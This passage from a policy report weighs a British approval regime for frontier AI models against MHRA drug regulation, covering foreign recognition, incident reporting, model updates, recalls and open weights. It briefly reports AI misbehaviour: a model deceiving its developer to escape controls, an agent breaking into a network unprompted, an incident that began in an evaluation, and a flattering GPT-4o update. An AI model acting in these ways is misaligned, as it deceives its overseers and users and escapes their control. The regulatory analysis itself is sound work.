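As of December 2026, no foreign approval exists that Britain could sensibly recognise, so if it required approval now it would have to do nearly all the work itself. It could still use two kinds of EU decision, though neither would establish that a model was safe enough to release. The Commission can formally designate a model as posing systemic risk, and Britain could use that designation to help decide which models need approval. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, Britain could treat the order as grounds for an urgent review.

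American law may change. If Congress passed the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, Britain might then have a decision to rely on.

### A model approved first in the United States

Suppose an American regulator has approved a hosted model that can find and exploit flaws in software, and its developer then applies to offer it in Britain.

The British regulator would first check that the model was the same product the foreign regulator had approved. It would compare the fingerprints of the weights, and the developer would have to list any differences in the filters, tools and computing limits. A compressed version sold in Britain to save money would count as a different product.

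The developer would also need to supply:

- the American assessors' full report, with their questions and its answers
- the test instructions, the computing budget and the raw transcripts, including failed and abandoned runs
- any conditions on the American approval, such as identity checks for users of the hacking tools
- any incidents since the assessment, and any refusal by another country

Britain could accept much of other regulators' evidence about what a model can do, because a version that can break into a simulated company network in a Maryland laboratory can also do so in London. British assessors might repeat only a few of the tests to check that they get similar results.

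Britain would need to retest the safeguards, because new attacks could already have made the American results out of date. The MHRA's faster route accepts foreign approvals up to two years old, which would be far too long for AI models. A limit of 60 or 90 days might be more sensible. Britain would also have to test anything different about the British service, such as identity checks that use British documents.

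British assessors would still have to judge the risk for themselves. A drug that damages American livers will probably damage British ones, so the FDA's reasons for caution apply in both countries. The harm from a model that can hack depends partly on the systems it attacks. If many British hospitals used old software that American hospitals had replaced, the same model would be more dangerous in Britain. An American regulator might also give little weight to victims abroad, or a lot of weight to keeping American companies ahead. Britain could therefore rely more safely on the American regulator's measurements than on its decision about whether to approve a model.

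The MHRA's recognition timetables give a rough idea of how long it might take to recognise another country's clearance of a model. The AI timetable suggested earlier gave assessors 50 days, a third of the MHRA's usual 150. On the same scale, Route A would take 20 days and Route B about 37. Most new frontier models would need Route B, because their new abilities are the reason for assessing them. A wait of about five weeks would weaken, but not remove, the British government's argument that mandatory testing could cut the country off from foreign models. If the two regulators assessed the model together from the start, the developer might be able to release it in both countries on the same day.

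### If the American assessment is secret

The American government could have good reasons to classify its report. A full account of how a model broke into a power company's network might help somebody else do it.

If the MHRA has a foreign regulator's approval letter but not its assessment report, the company cannot use the recognition procedure and must make a full national application. A British AI regulator should likewise require a full application if it learns only that a model passed abroad. The developer could speed this up by handing over its own test records and giving British testers full access to the model, but the testers would still have to repeat the assessment.

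The two governments could instead share the report through their existing intelligence channels. Under the medicines rule, the company supplies the documents, but here the developer might not be allowed to see the report about its own model. Britain would depend on American goodwill each time, and the United States could forbid it to pass the contents on.

Britain could more easily use a secret report to approve a model than to refuse one. A refused developer would want to know why, and might go to court. British courts can hear secret evidence in some national security cases, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the side that may not see it, but that lawyer usually cannot discuss the evidence with the client. A secret American objection would be even harder to act on. If the US government forced a developer to withdraw a model without explaining why, as it did with two of Anthropic's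 in June 2026, Britain would have good reason to pause its own approval but no grounds to cite in a written refusal.

American assessors could avoid much of this by writing their report in two parts. The open part would describe what they tested, how much time and computing power they used, and how far the model got. The working attacks would go in a secret annex. Britain could do most of its assessment from the open part and ask for the annex only when a result looked wrong or its own testers could not reproduce it.

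## Monitoring, changes and withdrawal after approval

Trials miss rare side effects, so Part 11 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 requires a company to keep looking for harm for as long as it holds a marketing authorisation.

### What the company must do

The company must record every suspected side effect it hears about and send the serious ones to the MHRA within 15 days. If it learns something that might change the balance of benefit and risk, it must tell the agency within three working days, as an MHRA witness explained to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). It must also file periodic safety reports, which reassess the drug's benefits and risks using everything learned so far. These are due every six months at first, then once a year for two years, and usually every three years after that.

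A new drug also needs a risk management plan, which the MHRA approves along with the drug. The plan lists the known risks, the gaps in the evidence, and what the company will do about both. For example, if the trials excluded pregnant women, the plan explains how the company will find out how the drug affects them. The MHRA can demand an updated plan at any time, or order a new safety study if a concern emerges after approval.

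### How a report becomes a signal

The Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, when the committee that ministers had set up after thalidomide started collecting doctors' reports of suspected side effects, according to the CHM's evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Now anyone who suspects that a medicine caused a side effect can report it. This brings in early warnings, but also many reports of problems that the medicine didn't cause. Many real side effects still go unreported, and a 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir put the typical share at 94%.

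The MHRA's assessors look for signals, patterns that suggest a new link between a medicine and a harm. They can compare a drug's reports with those for other drugs. If liver failure appears in 2% of reports about one drug and 0.5% of reports about the rest, the fourfold difference is a reason to look closer. They can also compare the number of cases with the number they would expect by chance. Suppose an illness strikes ten people per million each month, and six million people have had a vaccine in the past month. About 60 would have fallen ill anyway, so 200 reports would be alarming, but 40 would prove little either way because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

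Assessors then read the individual cases and check them against GP records and experience abroad. The MHRA's *Coronavirus vaccine* (2023) warns that Yellow Cards alone cannot give the true rate of a side effect or show which of two vaccines is safer.

Harms that are common anyway are the hardest to attribute to a medicine. By November 2021 the MHRA had received 33,006 reports of period problems after Covid vaccination, but its review did not support a link. The following year the EU's safety committee concluded that the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines might well cause heavy periods. By contrast, five reports of a very unusual blood clot were enough for the MHRA to open a detailed review of AstraZeneca's vaccine.

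### Blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine

The MHRA authorised AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine on 30 December 2020, and Britain had given over 11 million doses by 7 March. That week Austria and Denmark suspended it after reports of clots, and many other countries followed, according to an MHRA assessment from that month. Attention soon narrowed from clots in general, which are common, to clots in people with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, a combination unusual enough that doctors tend to remember it.

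On 18 March the MHRA advised people to keep having the vaccine. Its statement *UK regulator confirms that people should continue to receive the COVID-19 vaccine* described five possible cases of the unusual clots in the brain and said nobody had established that the vaccine caused them. Less than three weeks later, the MHRA reported 79 cases, including clots elsewhere in the body, and 19 deaths. It now considered the evidence of a link stronger.

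The table combines these figures with later counts from the MHRA and its *Coronavirus Vaccines* (2021). From April onwards, the rates are for first doses. Nearly all the cases occurred after a first dose.

| Data up to | Reported cases per million doses | Difference by age | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March 2021 | 0.5 (brain clots only) | Too few cases to tell | 18 March: keep vaccinating |
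| 31 March | 4 | Slightly higher in younger adults | 7 April: another vaccine preferable for healthy under-30s |
| 28 April | 10.5 | Higher in younger adults | 7 May: the same for healthy under-40s |
| 2 June | 14.2 | 19.8 at ages 18–49, 10.3 at 50 and over | Unchanged |
| 24 November | 15.3 | 21.1 at ages 18–49, 11.0 at 50 and over | Unchanged |

The reported rate rose about thirtyfold in eight months, although the vaccine had not changed. The March figure left out clots elsewhere in the body, and doctors got better at recognising the condition. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also said that Yellow Card reports generally increase after a public alert. Germany was already reporting four cases per million in mid-March, the rate Britain reached two weeks later, so the German figure was a better guide to the danger than Britain's own.

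The MHRA set no age limit. The change in advice came from the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which recommends who should get which vaccine. JCVI (2021) said the benefits far outweighed the risk for people aged 30 and over, but that healthy younger adults should preferably be offered a different vaccine. Covid was much less dangerous to them, and Britain had two other vaccines.

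The statistician David Spiegelhalter's team had estimated the AstraZeneca vaccine's risks and benefits for the regulator. Of every 100,000 people in their twenties who had the vaccine, they expected 1.1 to get one of these blood clots, according to Channel 4's *The UK's AstraZeneca blood clot announcement*. When infection rates were low, they expected vaccinating those people to prevent only about 0.8 intensive-care admissions over the next 16 weeks. For people in their sixties, the figures were 0.2 clots and about 14 admissions prevented.

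By late November the MHRA had recorded 427 cases and 74 deaths. No feasible trial would have clearly revealed the risk. AstraZeneca's trials had more than 23,000 participants, about half of whom received the vaccine. At 15.3 cases per million, the chance of at least one case among those vaccinated was about one in six. A trial would have needed about 196,000 vaccinated volunteers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, by the rule of three.

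One case could also be a coincidence. To be reasonably sure that the vaccine was responsible, researchers would want about six cases in the vaccinated group and none in the placebo group. To have an 80% chance of seeing at least six cases, a trial would need about 516,000 vaccinated people and as many again on placebo. That is more than a million volunteers, roughly 45 times as many as AstraZeneca had. Waiting for such a trial would also have led to more deaths, since Public Health England estimated that Covid vaccines prevented at least 6,000 deaths in the first three months of 2021.

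### Powers to restrict, suspend and recall

The MHRA dealt with the clots mainly by changing its advice, but it has stronger powers over authorised medicines. Under regulation 68, the licensing authority can vary, suspend or revoke a marketing authorisation if it thinks the medicine is harmful or does not work, or that its benefits no longer outweigh its risks. It can also act if the original application contained incorrect information or the company has broken the conditions of the authorisation. The company normally gets a chance to argue its case first, but the authority can suspend an authorisation urgently to protect public health.

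Regulation 69 lets the authority immediately suspend the sale and use of a medicine, either entirely or for particular batches. In exceptional circumstances, the authority can let patients already taking the medicine continue for a while. Under regulation 71, it can order the company to take all reasonably practicable steps to warn wholesalers, pharmacies, doctors and patients, and to recover the stock. It is illegal to sell a medicine while knowing, or having good reason to suspect, that it is suspended under regulation 69.

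### How the law grades changes

Companies also change their products after approval, and making them reapply each time would swamp the MHRA. The MHRA's *Variations to Marketing Authorisations (MAs)* (2025) says Britain mostly still follows the EU's guidelines, which sort changes by type:

- **Type IA** changes have little or no effect on the medicine, such as dropping a factory that the company no longer uses. The company can go ahead and tell the MHRA within a year, or immediately for the subtype called IAIN.
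- **Type IB** changes are still minor, such as some extensions of shelf life, but the company must notify the MHRA first. If the agency does not object within 30 days, the company can proceed.
- **Type II** changes could have a significant effect, such as a new use for the drug. They need approval first.
- **Extensions** include new strengths and new ways of taking the drug. The MHRA assesses them much like new applications.

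The MHRA's silence can count as consent for a Type IB change, but never for a new medicine. A change not listed in the guidelines is normally Type IB. The MHRA can still approve a larger change quickly. When the maker of tocilizumab, an existing drug, applied in December 2021 to add Covid-19 to the drug's uses, the MHRA agreed in 24 days by relying on an EU decision.

### Grading changes to an AI model

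A hosted model can change several times a week, so an AI regulator would need something similar. The table shows one way it might treat common changes to a model it has already cleared.

| Change | Suggested rule | When to be stricter |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Make the change, log it and report it later | If the prompt loosens refusals or lets the model act without asking |
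| Safeguard update | Tighten at once and notify the same day | If the update removes or weakens a protection, get approval first |
| Further training | Notify first, with results from a short set of tests | If scores move by more than an agreed amount, or the training targets a dangerous skill |
| Added tools | Get approval for tools that act on outside systems | If the tools give access to passwords, payments or other people's networks |
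| New generation | Make a full application | Always a full assessment |

The amount of code a developer changes is a poor guide to how the change should be graded. In July 2025, changes to the instructions given to xAI's chatbot Grok led it to praise Hitler on X, and xAI blamed code outside the underlying model. Further training can also have effects far beyond its subject. Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

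Small changes to a model's tools or computing power are the most likely to cause a big jump in capability. A model that can only describe an attack becomes much more dangerous when a developer lets it run commands and read the results. Raising the limit on how long a model can work may take only a one-number edit, but it may let the model finish tasks it used to abandon. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) therefore says a risk assessment should consider the software around a model and the computing power available while it runs.

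Short before-and-after tests, like those for checkpoints, would help a regulator grade such changes but would miss some problems. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, even about bad ideas. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

A developer could also turn a model into a very different one through a series of small updates, each too minor to need approval. To prevent this, the regulator could compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, not just with the previous version.

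The regulator would also have to watch for changes in the world around the model. Evusheld, an antibody drug for preventing Covid, cut infections by 77% in a trial that predated the Omicron variant. The MHRA authorised it in March 2022 with a warning that nobody knew how well it worked against Omicron. The MHRA later kept the authorisation in place because it still judged the drug worthwhile against the original virus, and the health service could decide whether to use it. A model's safeguards can similarly stop working when somebody invents a new attack. But no equivalent of the health service decides whether a chatbot reaches its users, so the regulator itself would have to reconsider the approval.

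### Which harms leave a report

Monitoring matters for AI partly because safeguards often fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past them about half the time when given ten attempts. The developer of a hosted model can search its logs for people who got past the safeguards. It can see a user asking for help to break into a network, or an agent breaking into one unprompted. It can also count requests to measure how heavily people use the model, whereas the MHRA has to estimate how many people took a drug.

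But harm often happens after the logged conversation ends. A user may copy out an answer and act on it weeks later, or spread an attack across several accounts and rival models so that no company sees the whole plan. Some business customers have contracts that stop the developer from keeping their conversations. Victims may not report the harm either. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, notes that people are often unaware when AI affects their rights. If software wrongly flags a worker for discipline, the worker may blame the manager and never report the software.

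Many AI harms will also be more like the period problems than the blood clots. A fraudulent email written by a model looks much like one written by a person, and criminals sent millions of fraudulent emails before chatbots existed. A rise in fraud after a release could have several causes, and investigators would not know how much fraud to expect without the model. An unusual piece of malware that turns up in several places soon after a release would be a better signal of harm from the model.

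To find either sort of pattern, a regulator would have to combine developers' logs with police records and reports from companies that had been attacked. Even the MHRA lacks good enough access to outside data. Pulse reported that in April 2026 the Covid inquiry recommended giving regulators easier access to health records for this kind of monitoring.

### What developers must report now

Britain does not require AI developers to report incidents, but the EU and California both do. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers that have signed the voluntary code of practice accept deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They have 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure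 and 10 days to report a death. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They also agree to look for incidents in news coverage and research, and to give users and outsiders a way to report them.

California's law took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and began in an evaluation,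 so lawyers could argue about whether a similar incident would count.

Both laws would probably cover a disaster, but they are less suited to picking up the weak early signs that come before one. The MHRA heard about the first five clot cases in March because doctors could report suspected harm without proof. An AI scheme could copy this by accepting reports of near misses from anyone, including the developer's staff and the companies that build on its models. It would then receive thousands of worthless reports and need people to sort them, as the MHRA does.

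Routine reports would have to be much more frequent than for medicines. A developer may replace a model before its first six-monthly report is due, so monthly reports would be more useful. Regulators could also share warnings, since British users might encounter a new form of misuse some weeks after American users do.

### Recalling a hosted model

Withdrawing a hosted model is easier than recalling a drug. In a drug recall, pharmacies have to find the affected boxes, and patients may never hear the warning. A developer can shut off a hosted model everywhere within minutes, or block one dangerous use and leave the rest running. It can then check its logs to see who had been using the model for that purpose. If a cloud company runs its own copy, a withdrawal order would have to bind that company too.

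Deciding when to act is difficult. A regulator that suspended a model at the first bad report could cut off hospitals and businesses because of a coincidence, but if the model was dangerous, waiting for proof would leave every user exposed in the meantime. With AI, the regulator could often limit the model while it investigated, for example by turning off the model's internet access. This would disrupt users less than a full suspension, so the regulator could justify it on weaker evidence.

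### Published weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

None of this works once the weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. For those 12 days it could have changed the model or switched it off. By 3 December the model led the open-weight field on a widely used index, Sebastian Raschka wrote that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

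Moonshot had tried to limit misuse by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October (*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed less than a fifth of the improvement. Users can also try to restore the missing skill with further training.

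Suppose testers had discovered on 5 November that the model could shut down a hospital's computers. Moonshot could have closed its own service and asked websites to delete the model's files. British authorities could have ordered cloud companies in the UK to stop offering the model. Anyone who had already downloaded it could have kept using it, and a safer version would not have replaced their copies. Moonshot could easily have fulfilled a duty like the one in regulation 71, to take all reasonably practicable steps, without recovering any of those copies.

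Monitoring also fails, because the company has no logs of what people do with their own copies. It might not learn about the problem until a victim works out which model caused it.

### Whether irreversible release needs a stricter test

Some medical treatments cannot be reversed, such as the gene editing in Casgevy, whose makers plan to follow trial patients for up to 15 years. If those patients develop cancer, the MHRA can stop doctors from giving Casgevy to anyone else. But after a developer publishes a dangerous AI model, new people can still start using it.

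Suppose a flaw leads to the same number of harmful uses each day whether a model is hosted or open. If the developer of the hosted model fixes the flaw after 30 days, while people keep using the open copies for two years, the open release does about 24 times as much harm. To keep the total harm the same, the regulator would have to limit the open model to about one twenty-fourth of the hosted model's daily rate. The real ratio could be higher, because users can remove an open model's safeguards, or lower, if defenders repair the weaknesses that the harmful uses exploit.

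The benefits of open weights last too. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that open weights let startups and governments use AI they could not otherwise get, and let independent researchers examine it directly. Hospitals can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone, and no company can take it away from them. A rule strict enough to prevent every open release would give up all of these benefits, even for models with no dangerous skills.

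*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with access depending on how well a developer has assessed the risks and shown the model to be safe. It found no widely adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly. The Centre for Future Generations criticises DeepSeek and Alibaba for publishing open models without presenting safety evaluations comparable to those for a similarly capable rival.

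There is a good case for a stricter test when a model would give the public a dangerous ability that no open model provides. The developer should have to show that the risk would be acceptable even if users removed every safeguard that can be removed, had better tools than exist today, and the release could not be corrected later. If the developer could show acceptable risk only for the hosted version, the regulator could clear that version and refuse permission to publish the weights. Refusal would prevent much less harm if the model added little to what people can already download.

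The extra ability may not stay exclusive for long. The *International AI Safety Report* put open models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. A refusal could therefore gain months, which would be useful if hospitals and software companies used them to fix their systems. Unless the Chinese authorities applied a similar test, a British refusal would gain very little time against a developer like Moonshot, which could publish from China anyway.

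## What a gate costs in delay, staff and lost access

A regulator that decides what may go on sale can err by approving something harmful or by delaying something useful. The victims of a harmful approval are easy to identify. Newspapers printed photographs of children whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and governments had to answer for the harm. But when someone dies of a heart attack a year before the approval of a drug that could have saved them, the death looks like any other from a heart attack. The family may never learn that the drug existed, so they have no reason to complain to the regulator.

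Officials therefore have more reason to fear approving a bad product than delaying a good one. Critics of drug regulation call the people who die waiting for a drug's approval an "invisible graveyard". The harm from delaying AI models would be just as hard to see. If criminals broke into a hospital's computers through a flaw that a delayed model would have found, nothing about the break-in would show that the delay had contributed to it.

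### Weighing delay against harm

Some simple algebra shows when a delay is worth it. Suppose extra checks hold up a product for *d* months, and a good product would do an amount of good *B* in each of them. There is a probability *p* that the product is harmful, in which case it would do harm *H*. If the checks catch a share *s* of harmful products, the delay is worthwhile when:

*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B* × *d*

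Suppose a drug spends six months in checks that catch half of all harmful drugs. It has a one in 20 chance of being harmful, and would otherwise save 100 lives a month. The delay is justified only if a harmful drug would kill more than 22,800 people. If a good drug would save only one life a month, the figure falls to 228.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did a much more careful version of this calculation in 2019. Drug trials conventionally allow a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Using American data on the burden of disease, they estimated that the best threshold was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these estimates, the usual standard is much too strict for some diseases and slightly too lax for others.

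For an AI model, *B* is only what the new model adds to the models people can already use, which may not be much over two months. *H* could be very large. But nobody has good estimates of *p* or *s*, so the formula cannot settle the argument about AI. It still shows that a regulator should move faster when a model offers a big improvement and the plausible harm is limited.

### Estimates of lives lost

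The idea of a "drug lag" came partly from comparing the United States with Britain. In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell studied new drugs introduced in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many were sold only in Britain as were sold only in the United States. For most of that decade, Britain relied on its voluntary committee.

The same year, the economist Sam Peltzman examined the 1962 American law that made companies prove their drugs worked. The number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, and he concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. But a count of new drugs exaggerates what patients lost, because the fall had begun before 1962 and many of the older drugs didn't work. By 1984, the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products it had approved under the previous law and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

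Critics often cite beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which revisits Thierer and Chilson's 2023 argument, says the FDA approved propranolol three years after it was available in Europe. According to the article, the FDA took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure and angina, and experts estimate that beta-blocker delays caused thousands of deaths a year. In the 1970s, Wardell estimated that practolol, a beta-blocker sold in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year.

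That number is possible. In a Norwegian trial published in April 1981, 98 of 945 heart attack survivors who took the beta-blocker timolol died, against 152 of 939 on a placebo. That is about one fewer death for every 17 people treated, so treating 170,000 people would have prevented about 10,000 deaths over 17 months, the trial's average follow-up. But the evidence from earlier trials was weaker, and the FDA approved timolol for heart attack survivors about seven months after the Norwegian results came out.

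The estimates also assume that patients went without the drugs because they lacked approval. But American doctors could prescribe propranolol for unapproved uses as soon as it was on the market, and many were slow to use beta-blockers even after approval. Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found that only 21% of eligible elderly heart attack survivors in New Jersey received them between 1987 and 1992. Practolol also damaged some patients' eyes and scarred the lining of the abdomen, so its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s. Any estimate of the American lives practolol would have saved should therefore include the injuries it would have caused.

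The best-known attempt to weigh the benefits of drug regulation against its harms is Dale Gieringer's, published in the Cato Institute's journal in 1985. He estimated that by being stricter than foreign regulators, the FDA prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade, while its delays caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade. The range for deaths is wide mainly because he had to guess what would have happened to drugs and patients under another system.

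In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues used better data to study a narrower question, the effect of the fees that Congress introduced in 1992 to speed up FDA reviews. They estimated the benefit of faster access at the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, by converting economic gains rather than counting patients who survived. Their extreme upper estimate of the harm, based on drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, was 56,000 years. If they were roughly right, much of the harm from delay came from having too few reviewers, and more funding could reduce it while keeping the approval requirement.

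### Estimates of harm prevented

Nobody can observe what a rejected drug would have done if approved, but thalidomide comes closest because other countries sold it. The drug harmed about 2,000 British babies. The United States had roughly four and a half times as many births as Britain, so similar use there might have harmed about 9,000. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, most of them harmed by samples that the company had given doctors, ostensibly for research. On this rough estimate, stopping one drug prevented about as much harm as Gieringer's upper figure for a decade.

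Most of what drug regulation prevents is undramatic. In 2017 the FDA published 22 case studies of products that looked promising in phase 2 trials but failed in phase 3. Fourteen were ineffective, one was unsafe, and seven were both. The FDA chose these cases to make a point, so they do not show how often such failures happen. But without a requirement for large trials, companies could have sold some of these products based on the early results.

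Approval also fails to stop some serious harm. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, passed the FDA's review in 1999. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States before its maker withdrew it in 2004. Harm that approval failed to prevent can't be counted as a benefit of approval, which makes it difficult to compare deaths from unsafe drugs with deaths from delay. The evidence supports requiring proof and funding prompt reviews better than it supports either a very strict regulator or none.

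### How far Britain lags

Britain left the EU's approval system at the start of 2021. Between 2021 and 2024, the MHRA approved 99 new active substances, compared with 124 in Switzerland, 127 in the EU and 219 in the United States, according to Jallow and colleagues. Britain's typical lag was 7.9 months, 2.6 months longer than the EU's. The researchers found a bigger difference in a statistical model that included the years before Brexit, with MHRA approval times 114% longer than the EMA's.

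The MHRA did not cause all of this delay, since it cannot review a medicine until the company applies. In 2021 the MHRA approved 35 novel medicines and the EMA approved 40, and five reached the EU first. Imperial College London reported that two of the companies behind those five said they had waited for EU approval before applying in Britain.

A larger study, *Review times for new drugs and submission delays* (Papanicolas, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such waits explain more of the difference between countries than slow reviews do. It tracked 241 drugs that American or European regulators approved between 2014 and 2018. Regulators' median review times ranged only from 9.2 months in Japan to 14.1 at the EMA, while the median delay before companies applied ranged from zero in the United States to 18.5 months in Australia. The study does not cover Britain separately because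 Britain was still in the EU system for most of the period.

They also found that companies applied to sell their more useful drugs in more countries. Australia received applications for 87% of drugs with moderate or high therapeutic value, but only 54% of those with low value. The ABPI, the British drug industry's trade body, says in *Are NHS patients keeping up with European neighbours* that about a third of medicines licensed in the United States are not licensed in Europe or the UK. Patients have probably lost less than that figure suggests, because the missing drugs are likely to include many of the less useful ones.

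A licence also doesn't mean that the NHS will supply the drug. According to ABPI figures, the decision on access in England came an average of 332 days after MHRA approval. That is longer than Britain's whole approval lag. A general-purpose AI model would not usually have to wait for a similar national payment decision.

### Staff, fees and independence

Staines (2021) reported in *UK's drugs regulator sets pace with drug approvals* that the MHRA was facing job cuts in the same week in September 2021 that it approved new drugs for cancer and eczema. Brexit had ended its paid work assessing drugs for the EU. The cuts may have contributed to the backlog of early 2024, which the agency cleared by December after hiring more assessors. The MHRA says its headcount rose from 1,416 in 2024 to 1,693 in 2026, and it now reports a financial surplus. Most of its staff do work other than assessing new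 drugs, such as inspecting factories, investigating side effects, regulating medical devices and making reference materials for laboratories.

Drug companies' fees pay for most of the MHRA's work on medicines. Until April 2023, a full national application for a new active substance cost £92,753. The agency raised its fees that month and again in April 2025, and planned to consult on future fees in the summer of 2026 (MHRA, 2026). The FDA charges more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, but waives the fee for some small companies.

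Taxpayers fund AISI, which gets £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter. The money pays for research and computing as well as tests of new models. The five developers imagined earlier would submit 26 models a year. Dividing the whole budget by that number gives about £3.1 million per model, which a frontier developer could easily pay but a university laboratory could not.

Finding staff might be harder than finding money. If assessors spent 50 days on each of those 26 models, they would be assessing between three and four at a time on average. With 30 specialists on each, the regulator would need about 107, roughly as many as AISI has for all its work. Thirty is a guess, and separate teams for early review and final decisions would raise the total. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says AISI has attracted top technical talent although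 it pays less than the private sector. It would have to keep doing so on a larger scale while developers tried to hire the same people.

Fees can make this easier, because income rises with the number of applications. But they also tie the regulator to the companies it judges. The FDA negotiates its fee programme and review targets with the drug industry every five years, before Congress renews the programme. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies paying fees. If five developers supplied its income equally, its staff would know that losing one applicant would cut the budget by a fifth.

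A compulsory yearly levy would be safer than a fee for each model. Parliament could base it on a company's British revenue, as long as the company had to pay even in years when it didn't apply for approval. The regulator would then lose less money by refusing a model or taking longer over it. A levy would not help with a company that left Britain altogether, so the regulator would still need some public funding, which ministers can cut when they dislike a decision.

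### The critics' case against approving AI models

Critics of AI licensing first point to the benefits that would be lost. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists uses of AI that licensing could delay, including reading medical scans, discovering drugs and finding security flaws. It contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to develop with the 10 to 15 months a model may last.

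This comparison counts discovery and trials as though they were part of the regulator's review, which took the MHRA a median of 162 days for new drugs in spring 2026. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation is the testing a company does beforehand, not the agency's decision. AI developers already do much of their own testing, so an approval rule would add the cost of any tests they would otherwise have skipped, as well as the wait for a decision. Even a two-month wait would be a large part of a model's life.

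The critics also worry that a gate would entrench incumbents. Large companies can hire lawyers and survive a delayed launch, while start-ups, universities and open-source developers often cannot. Sam Altman's request for licensing in 2023 strengthened this worry, since OpenAI was ahead at the time. A compute threshold would exempt most small developers, because training a model above it is so expensive. But it would not help a new company trying to catch up with the leaders, who have most reason to fear that sort of competitor. Lower fees for new entrants and free help with the first application would reduce that disadvantage.

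The AI Now Institute also worries about regulatory capture, but sees the extra friction as part of the purpose of requiring approval. Without it, faults may come to light by harming people who never chose to take part in a test.

Free speech is a more serious objection in the United States than in Britain. Models produce text and images, so critics regard a licensing requirement as a "prior restraint", an official ban on speech before anyone hears it. American courts are very suspicious of such bans. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film approval system but did not rule out all such systems. It required the censor to go to court quickly and prove that the film was unlawful. An AI rule modelled on medicines would have difficulty meeting that requirement, because regulation 58 puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

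Britain has no equivalent of the First Amendment. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression, but allows restrictions that have a basis in law and are necessary for purposes such as public safety or preventing crime. Britain already makes it an offence to supply many films on disc without a classification from the British Board of Film Classification. An AI regulator would find it much easier to defend testing whether a model could break into networks than judging the political content of its answers. Parliament could bar the regulator by law from judging political content.

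The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warns that officials would use an approval power to punish companies they disliked. A case from American drug regulation supports the worry about political interference. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's decision to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge found that she had acted for political reasons and ordered the agency to lift the restriction. The case also shows why companies and the public need a right to challenge decisions. That right would be even more important in an AI version of the British system, because ministers are the legal licensing authority for medicines in Britain.

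### Would a British rule drive models away?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, objected to a British law for a different reason. He said the challenge would come if Britain legislated and then "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

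Drug companies' behaviour gives Reynolds some support. Imperial College London put the UK at 2.4% of global healthcare spending and the EU at 22%, so a separate British application is worth less to a company than an EU one. In the study of 241 drugs, companies applied about two months earlier for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of market size. The EU's market is about nine times Britain's, a difference of 2.2 units, so on this pattern companies would apply in Britain four or five months later than in the EU. This estimate is rough, and the researchers found only an association.

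But a delay does much less harm than a loss of access. Switzerland, which has its own regulator and a smaller population than Britain, approved more new drugs than Britain between 2021 and 2024, though typically 11.4 months late. Papanicolas and colleagues also found that companies sought approval for valuable drugs about six months sooner than for others. If AI developers behaved the same way, Britain would get most of the important models but wait longer for them.

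AI developers may not behave in quite the same way as drug companies. A drug company may hold a product back from a country because a low price there could lower prices elsewhere. A hosted model needs no separate factory or price negotiation, so entering another market is cheap. But the developer can also leave in an afternoon, and it may worry more about setting a precedent for other governments than about losing British customers.

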